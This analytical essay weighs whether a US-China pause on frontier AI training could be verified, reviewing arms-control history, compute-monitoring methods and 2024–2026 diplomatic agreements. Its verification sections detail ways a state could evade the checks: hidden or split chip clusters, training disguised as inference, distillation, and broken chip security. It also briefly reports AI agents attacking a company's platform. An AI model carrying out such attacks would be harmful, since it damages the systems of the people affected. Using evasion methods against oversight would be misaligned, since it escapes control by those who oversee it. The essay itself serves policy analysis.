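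A third study, by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009), tested the effect of turnover directly, using alliances from 1919 to 1989. When a new leader with different supporters came to power, non-democracies became more likely to abandon an alliance early, while the change made little difference in democracies. This counts against the view from Beijing, though commitments to an ally are easier to keep than commitments to a rival, and the recent American withdrawals came after the period studied.

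Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) examines a promise by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments. Countries with a strong rule of law kept it better, but competitive elections did not seem to help. This suggests that independent courts may matter more than voting, but China scores poorly on both, so the result gives no reason to expect China to keep its agreements. Perry's *Credible Autocracies* (2021) finds that states dominated by one party have military disputes with one another about as often as democracies do, but this finding concerns disputes rather than compliance with agreements.

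These results justify some extra caution about non-democracies. They come nowhere near showing that a one-party state's promises are worthless.

### Inspection or regime

The arms cases fit better with a simpler explanation, that countries cheat where others are least able to see them.

| Agreement and country | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet Union | No inspections | A vast secret programme |
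| Biological Weapons Convention, China | No inspections | A programme until the late 1980s, according to Washington |
| ABM Treaty, Soviet Union | Satellites | One illegal radar, later dismantled |
| INF Treaty, Soviet Union | Inspectors at bases and a factory | 1,846 missiles destroyed, some others undeclared |
| INF Treaty, Russia after 2001 | Satellites and spies | A banned cruise missile, according to Washington |
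| Treaty of Versailles, democratic Germany | Inspectors at home until 1927, none abroad | Secret bases abroad |
| Nuclear test moratorium, China | Sensors that can miss small tests | No large tests, disputed small ones |

The most useful comparison is the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, when the same party, under the same leader, kept a missile treaty that provided for inspections and broke a biological weapons treaty that did not. Its form of government cannot explain the difference. After 1991 the government changed, but outsiders still could not inspect Russia's military biological laboratories, and by the American account the violation continued.

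Inspections may get too much credit here, because governments tend to admit inspectors when they already mean to comply. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, whereas Stalin would have refused both the inspectors and the treaty. If so, willingness to admit inspectors is better evidence of a government's intentions than the number of parties it allows. The cases also differ in the weapons involved, since missiles are easier to count than germs. AI models are more like germs because engineers can copy and hide them, but the data centres that train the largest models are more like missiles.

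Premise 3 is therefore right about agreements that rest on trust alone, and the Soviet germ programme is reason enough not to sign such an agreement with China on frontier AI. The premise is a weak objection to an agreement with good inspections. China's political system still matters, because a closed state needs more inspection than an open one and may be less willing to accept it.

A broader study could test this by recording, for every arms agreement since 1918, who governed each signatory, what the others could inspect and which breaches came to light later. Undiscovered breaches would be hard to count, and they are probably most common in closed states. Chinese archives on the old germ programme would help, but Beijing is unlikely to open them soon.

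A quicker test is available at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that China, Russia and the United States open their nuclear test sites to one another, and the Chinese news site Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) says that the talks have touched on such visits. One visit could not establish what happened in June 2020. But if China let American scientists leave instruments in its tunnels, and America let Chinese scientists do the same in Nevada, Washington would have much better evidence of what a one-party state will accept than the nature of the Communist Party provides. If China backed out of its own proposal after America had offered equal access, the case for premise 3 would be stronger.

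## Whether a pause on AI could be verified

Countries keep arms agreements better when others can check on them, yet they seldom agree to thorough checks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who can tell whether a base hides banned missiles can also see how well the guards do their job and which aircraft cannot fly. An inspection open enough to reveal cheating may therefore expose secrets useful in war, and a government may prefer an arms race to exposing them.

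Their clearest case is Iraq, which had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. It hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam feared that the United States would use them to overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

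Coe and Vaynman put the argument into a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches. Secret arming costs *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ. The other state notices it with probability τ. Let *G* be what the cheat gains if it succeeds, and *S* what the agreement saves the two states together compared with a breakdown. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the agreement can hold when

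[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, since the agreement ends if the arming succeeds or is detected, and the right side is what the state can expect to gain. With *S* = 10, *G* = 50, *k* = 1 and λ = 0.1, inspectors need a one-in-three chance of detecting the arming in each period. If cheating succeeds twice as fast (λ = 0.2), they need a chance of almost nine in ten.

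Security limits how much monitoring an agreement can include, because if inspectors learn too much, their government may gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays below that limit. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible in the model, even over a decisive weapon. Premise 1, that AI decides military and economic power, therefore makes a pause harder to verify but does not rule it out. The prospects for a pause depend largely on whether inspectors can check AI without learning its secrets.

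### Where AI fits

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of this trade-off depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one. The second is integration, meaning how widely armies and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

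One study classified 24 kinds of arms technology. Long-range missiles became easy to limit once they looked different from space rockets. In 1964, American and Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed, largely because both kinds of rocket used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s, missiles were kept in silos, unlike space rockets, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell from military ones, but countries admit inspectors because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft.

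Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. These include cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites, and almost no arms control agreements cover such technologies. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because signs of a military purpose would be deep in the source code and many weapons and products would use the same algorithms.

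This is convincing for military software but less so for a halt on large training runs. Inspectors would have to find the chips and tell training from other work, but not military models from civilian ones, because the halt would apply to every developer. Inspections could still expose secrets, because data centres hold companies' models and customers' data. This would be a bigger problem for Beijing. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a country less if it has a free press and private firms own the sites.

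### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four checks:

- Developers describe their declared computing accurately.
- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
- Known data centres do no undeclared work.
- No large group of AI chips is hidden elsewhere.

A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so good meters in known buildings achieve little if nobody looks for hidden buildings. A complete halt on large training runs is easier to check than a rule about how to train safely, because inspectors don't have to judge whether a new model is safe. Pacing and perplexity limits would require all four checks.

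Verification would begin with the chips. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few manufacturers, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would also need access to Huawei's suppliers in China.

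Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

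Next, each government would declare its data centres. The commentary on MIRI's draft treaty suggests starting with the largest. Sites with more than 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 might have to register within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. Scher and colleagues admit that this gives a cheat time to move chips out of the smaller sites before those sites have to register.

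### Inside a declared data centre

Power meters are the most promising new tool. When thousands of chips train one model together, they calculate, exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Running a finished model for customers, known as inference, doesn't produce this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among inference. The meter detected most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. A cheat using it would need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time, and a longer run would give the meter more days to detect it.

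Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, would reveal more about what the chips are computing, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler option of tapping the connection between a data centre and the outside world.

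Inspectors would then need to check the work without seeing it. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on LessWrong, describes one way to do this. A simple machine records a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of every file that leaves the data centre. A second machine, sealed so that neither side can read its contents, repeats a small random sample of the calculations and compares fingerprints. It reports only whether the sample matched and obeyed the treaty. An article in Lawfare argues that similar cryptography could let the United States and China check on each other without revealing their secrets. If this works, it removes much of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

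Chips could also keep signed records of their computations. Nvidia, Huawei and others already build some of the necessary security into their chips, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried the approach in confidential tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security would withstand a hostile government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip. Chipmakers cannot repair many such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

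### Spies, satellites and whistle-blowers

A hidden data centre would have no meters installed under a treaty, so finding it would depend on older methods such as satellite imagery. Satellites are good at detecting data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips need. That many chips fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building that size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to identify because it can use the same cooling units as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

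Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Building a data centre underground or under water might hide it from satellites, but would involve more builders and suppliers who could reveal it.

OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet such employees in person, so that a government cannot easily silence one, and offer rewards for reporting a violation. These programmes need little new technology, but they would work less well against a small, loyal team under constant watch. Such teams will become easier to assemble as AI does more of the engineering.

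Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. The table shows how soon each layer could be useful and what it would probably miss.

| Layer | How soon | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistle-blowers | Now | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Now | People who lie well |
| National intelligence, including satellites | Now | Many sites below 10,000 chips, and some larger disguised ones |
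| Power meters and re-run samples | After trials and installation | Small runs within the margin of error |
| Network taps | Partial taps sooner, full ones probably in years | Traffic that the partial taps do not see |
| Security features in chips | Probably years | Runs on older chips, or by anyone who breaks the security |

Baker and colleagues designed the whole scheme to catch the use of thousands of chips for months, so smaller projects could escape several layers at once. The technical layers need factories and testing as well as research. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, proposes equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. But if Washington and Beijing wanted a pause next month, they would have to rely mainly on people, satellites and chip counts.

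### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a government hides *N* chips as fast as H100s. At full speed each performs about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. A run of *C* operations then takes

*C* / (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

Proposed bans start at anything from 10^24 FLOP, in MIRI's treaty, to 10^27, in two plans that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

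| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The time it took to detect past arms control violations is not encouraging. It took defectors to expose the Iraqi and Soviet biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet one came to light 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons. Satellites did spot the illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk before it was operational. A hidden data centre would be harder to detect than the radar but easier than the weapons programmes.

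Nobody has published the odds of finding a secret training site, but they would depend heavily on the size of the training run. Suppose a 10,000-chip site takes six months to build, and spies and satellites have a 5% chance of finding it in any month. They would have only a 30% chance of finding it before it completes a run of 10^25 FLOP, but over a 99% chance before it reaches 10^27 FLOP. If a 100,000-chip site is easier to spot, with a 20% chance each month, they would have about a 97% chance of finding it before it reaches 10^27 FLOP.

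A cheat could therefore break MIRI's limit long before anyone noticed. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would use less compute than DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download. If it takes about 10^27 FLOP to build something clearly more dangerous than today's models, inspectors would have years to find a site of 10,000 chips and many months to find one of 100,000. A low limit is useful because it gives inspectors this time to catch a cheat before the cheat gains anything. The same reasoning explains the treaty's limit on unmonitored groups of chips, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

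Premise 4, that cheating could not be detected in time, looks too pessimistic for a halt that starts soon, given these figures. It would be right if a much smaller training run could produce a decisive system, or if one government owned all of the million or so untraced chips. A million chips could perform 10^27 operations in a month, though they would need about a gigawatt of power.

### What would wear the checks down

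Better algorithms shrink the margin every year. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by about two-thirds a year during a halt, the run that takes 10,000 chips 7.9 years today would take the same chips less than 11 months if it started two years from now. A cheat would therefore finish soonest by waiting those two years, taking just under three years in total instead of almost eight.

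MIRI's treaty restricts research for this reason, but research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Large experiments need many chips, so the meters would detect some forbidden research, but they would miss theoretical work done on a whiteboard. Baker and colleagues think that nobody can keep a given AI capability out of reach for ever, and that checks can only gain time to prepare defences. Such checks would be enough for a pause of a year or two, but their limits count against a halt meant to last decades.

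A state could cheat without building anything conspicuous by training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000. But each additional site increases the risk of discovery. If inspectors had a 2% chance of finding each site in a given month, they would have a 33% chance of finding at least one of the twenty that month. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips instead of searching for buildings, because a missing chip matters wherever it is.

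A cheat could also download an open-weight model, which skips the largest part of training, and improve it by reinforcement learning spread over many small runs. MIRI's treaty sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for such later training, but 100 chips in a shipping container could reach it in 29 days at the speed assumed above. Reinforcement learning consists largely of letting a model attempt tasks, which looks much like serving customers, so a power meter may not tell them apart. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, needs less compute than the original training, and a developer can collect those outputs through ordinary accounts.

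Checking only the total compute used in training, or how a data centre divides its time between training and inference, would therefore probably not be enough, as *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also argues. A halt could reliably prevent much larger base models, but it could not stop people from getting better performance from existing ones. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with equal perplexity still improved at about half the usual pace, which gives a rough idea of how much progress might continue despite a halt.

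### Rules on weapons

A large training run uses megawatts of power for weeks or months. But a drone that chooses its own target may have the same camera, chip and motors as one that waits for a pilot's order, and differ only by a few lines of code. An army can change that code overnight, so inspectors would need continual access to it, which would also show an enemy how to jam or deceive the drone. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is therefore much worse for autonomous weapons than for training, and sealed computers would help less because they cannot accompany a drone into battle.

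Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where nobody can verify limits on a technology, governments should set rules on behaviour. Other countries can sometimes see what a weapon did even if they cannot read its code. But they learn of a violation only after it has done harm, and even then they may not know whether a person or a program gave the order. They can therefore check a rule against attacking hospitals, since the damage is visible whoever chose the target, but mostly cannot check a rule that a human must approve each shot.

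Some rules need hardly any checking. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, if a government would gain so little from cheating that λ*G* is smaller than *k*, the right side is negative and the agreement holds even when τ is zero. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons probably meets this condition, because a government that broke it would gain a few minutes at most.

Letting AI launch conventional strikes is more tempting than letting it launch nuclear ones, because speed can decide whether a missile battery survives. Trump and Xi recently agreed that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Each side can probably trust the other not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, because that restraint is in the other's own interest. For large missile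 attacks on ships or airfields, each would need some evidence that humans are in control, such as a description of who gives the order and regular exercises that it may watch.

### What would persuade a sceptic

No method will detect everything, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws this lesson from the dispute over how many inspections to allow each year in the nuclear test-ban talks. Each side's number was a political judgement about tolerable uncertainty, not a figure from seismologists. Sceptics of an AI agreement could make their own judgement more useful by stating in advance what size of hidden computing cluster worries them and how soon inspectors would have to find it.

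Engineers could then test the methods in declared data centres. An American team would hide training runs among ordinary work at an American site, and Chinese inspectors would try to find them using meters both countries had agreed on. The two sides would swap roles at a Chinese site. To be 95% confident that the meters catch at least nine runs in ten, the inspectors would have to catch 29 in a row. If each test took a few days, both countries could finish within months. They would reveal little secret information if the hidden runs used a model that was already public.

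Testing whether hidden sites can be found would be more expensive. Each government could move several thousand chips to an undisclosed place on its own territory and give its own intelligence service six months to find them, using only satellite images and other information a foreigner could obtain. Nobody would repeat this 29 times, so some doubt would remain. But premise 4 would be much stronger if the searchers repeatedly failed to find a site of 100,000 chips, and hard to defend if they regularly found sites of 10,000.

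There are people who could run verification trials. In November, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers examined the possibilities and limits of joint verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare the necessary measures.

Some sceptics doubt that detecting violations would matter. NIPP (2026), an American institute critical of arms control, argues that Washington is slow to accuse others of violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and that it keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. A written rule might answer this objection, though a successful test of power meters would not. For example, if a government refused inspectors access to a suspected site for two weeks, the rule could allow the other side to resume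 training without having to prove cheating.

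## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused on AI

Since 2024 the United States and China have made several agreements on AI that need almost no verification, so they do not depend on first testing power meters or network taps. Two concern how militaries use AI, and the others concern how the two governments talk about it. None limits what either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

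American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. Washington said beforehand that it expected no joint statement and would not negotiate over its technology controls. In the meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese protested against the controls. Both sides called the talks constructive but held no second round before Biden left office.

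The first substantive agreement came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the nuclear point in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement is a political statement with no legal force and no provision for inspections.

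The agreement is also narrow. It still allows AI to help detect an incoming missile, estimate where it will land and recommend a response. A president who had five minutes to decide and simply accepted the software's recommendation would still be complying with the agreement's wording. The United States had already adopted the same rule for itself in 2022, so it gave up nothing and gained Beijing's public agreement, which an American official had asked for in May 2024.

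### The dialogue and the incident channel

The next steps came under Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A week before the visit, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue led by Scott Bessent, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold such a dialogue, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

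Officials discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Officials whose main job was tariffs were therefore handling most of the AI talks, which may help explain why the results concerned communication and not weapons.

Each government published its own account at the end of Xi's visit, on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages, which match in substance. The two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

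They also use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The American name could mislead, because the dialogue covers AI in general and neither government has promised to discuss a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense.

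Neither passage defines an incident, names the officials who would answer a call or sets a deadline for reporting. The accident at OpenAI in July shows why a definition would be useful. American AI agents attacked an American company's platform, so Washington could have treated it as a domestic matter. But if they had entered a Chinese network, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly what had happened and, above all, whether anyone had sent them.

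Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told her that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Wu found no major breakthrough on the countries' fundamental differences.

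### The White House accord

Trump set limits on this cooperation within a day. As he left the White House on 26 September, he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he also ruled out joining forces with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His reason was the American lead, not a claim that the Communist Party would cheat. Nixon had the same reason for refusing to offer a freeze on missiles with several warheads.

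On the morning of 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Later that day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up under its two pages:

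1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team tests whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and it leaves open whether Congress or a regulator should later turn the measures into rules. It includes no commitment to slow down. The outside auditor resembles the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed two weeks earlier.

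The accord gives China very little assurance, because it binds no government and Beijing cannot check whether a board committee in California reads its auditors' reports. The two governments could still discuss it in their dialogue. If Washington asked Beijing to have DeepSeek and Alibaba adopt the same four layers, neither country would lose ground in the race, and each would learn how the other's companies test their models.

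China's foreign ministry was more welcoming in public. On the day Trump signed the accord, it said it was willing to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing gave up nothing by saying this, because the dialogue does not require it to restrain any laboratory.

### The Shenzhen understanding

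Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report of the interview, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

- People "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
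- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones, which then find and choose their own targets. The first version would forbid this unless people also took part in the drones' decisions. Under the third, the general's order would be enough. Under the second, the answer would depend on whether the attack counts as one "major" action or as many minor strikes. Bessent did not say what "major" meant, or whether a human who is "involved" must approve an action or may only watch it. The Reuters report also mentions "other safeguards" but doesn't name any.

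The Chinese account is much less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention armed forces in that passage or report any agreement on AI. Beijing may accept Bessent's version, because it fits what Xi has said since 2023. But the public evidence for this broader understanding is one American official's interview, whereas both governments reported the Lima statement. Udinmwen reported that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

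It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session.

Trump used the same summit to oppose global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged, but their disputes over chips and export controls remained. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten those controls, with new measures that also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

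Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, but that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The whole record fits his distinction, since the Trump administration treats accidental war as a problem it shares with China and AI development as a contest.

### Votes and declarations

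The two governments have cooperated less in multilateral talks, at least on weapons. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, but both resolutions covered only civilian uses. They have disagreed with most other countries, and sometimes with each other, about autonomous weapons.

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
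| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The 2023 resolution passed by 152 votes to four and mainly asked the UN Secretary-General for a report. A committee approved the 2025 text by 156 votes to five. That text urged countries to finish drafting the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiations. In A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed non-binding principles, such as thorough testing and human responsibility for AI weapons.

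China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that learn in ways people don't expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China, and it would not cover development. The United States argues that the existing laws of war are enough. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each shot.

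The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which countries banned blinding lasers in 1995. A group of experts had until the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, to propose elements of an agreement. The convention works by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia could each block a result. Even a successful conference could realistically have done little more than open negotiations.

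American support for these texts fell away after Trump returned to office, while China's position changed much less. The likely reason is that Trump dislikes international rules on AI, whoever else signs them. China's form of government cannot explain the American change, because China was a one-party state throughout, and the rivalry also began before 2025. Trump has been more willing to make vague promises to Xi in person, perhaps because nobody can vote on what they mean.

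### What the armed forces ordered

While diplomats discussed human control, both armed forces were buying machines that need less of it. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. The Pentagon reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline, but it still asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 budget year. In July 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, ordered the army to equip every squad with small attack drones by the end of the following fiscal year, though soldiers fly most drones of this kind by remote control.

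In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". This made premise 5, that falling behind is worse than the risks of continuing, an instruction to the military.

China displayed uncrewed fighters and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade is weak evidence of what an army can use in battle, but Chinese state television has since shown a single soldier supervising about 200 drones, too many for one person to examine every target.

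None of this breaks the Lima statement, and it probably doesn't break the Shenzhen understanding either. An officer who launches a swarm is a human involved in the operation. The two governments have therefore agreed to keep a person at the top of the chain of command while their engineers remove people from the levels below.

### A ceiling or a first step

For a pause, the most useful thing to know about each agreement is what a government would have to do to break it.

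| Agreement | Public evidence | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Both governments' accounts | A nuclear launch that no person had decided on |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' accounts | Refusing to meet |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' accounts | Leaving an urgent call unanswered |
| Human involvement in major operations, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | A large attack that software started by itself |

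A government could avoid every one of these breaches while training the largest model it could afford. People who think rivalry makes a pause unworkable can reasonably see these limits as the most the two governments will accept. On their reading, Washington and Beijing will agree to avoid an accidental war, because both would lose by it, but will refuse anything that affects who leads. Trump's remarks on 26 September and the new chip controls in November both fit this reading, as does ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), in which analysts describe AI as a shared risk but expect competition to hinder cooperation.

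The more hopeful reading is that these are early steps. In 2024 the two governments could not agree on a second meeting about AI. Two years later they had a standing dialogue and a planned incident channel, and by Bessent's account they had extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to all major operations. An incident channel would also help during a pause, which would produce ambiguous cases much like the radioactive leaks under the 1963 test ban.

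Supporters of both readings can cite the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, and less than seven weeks later they signed the test ban treaty. The crisis had led to both agreements, so the hotline did not cause the treaty. The first limits on long-range missiles came nine years later, and the arsenals grew throughout that time.

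A closer model for the AI channel is a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel needs a similar rule on what each side must report, and it also needs Beijing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan. If a political dispute closed the AI channel too, officials could lose it just when they most needed to know whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate.

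The past two years fit the idea of a ceiling on what the two governments will agree to, but that doesn't establish that rivalry set it. Trump has also refused to slow American companies at home, where doing so wouldn't depend on a foreign government keeping a promise. Neither government has publicly offered the other a joint halt to training, or even a joint limit on its pace. Beijing has called for cooperation, but it has had no such public offer to accept or reject.

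Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on what counts as an incident and who would answer calls about one, and Beijing could issue its own statement confirming what Bessent said about major operations. None of this would slow either country's laboratories, so the race is not a good reason for either leader to refuse.
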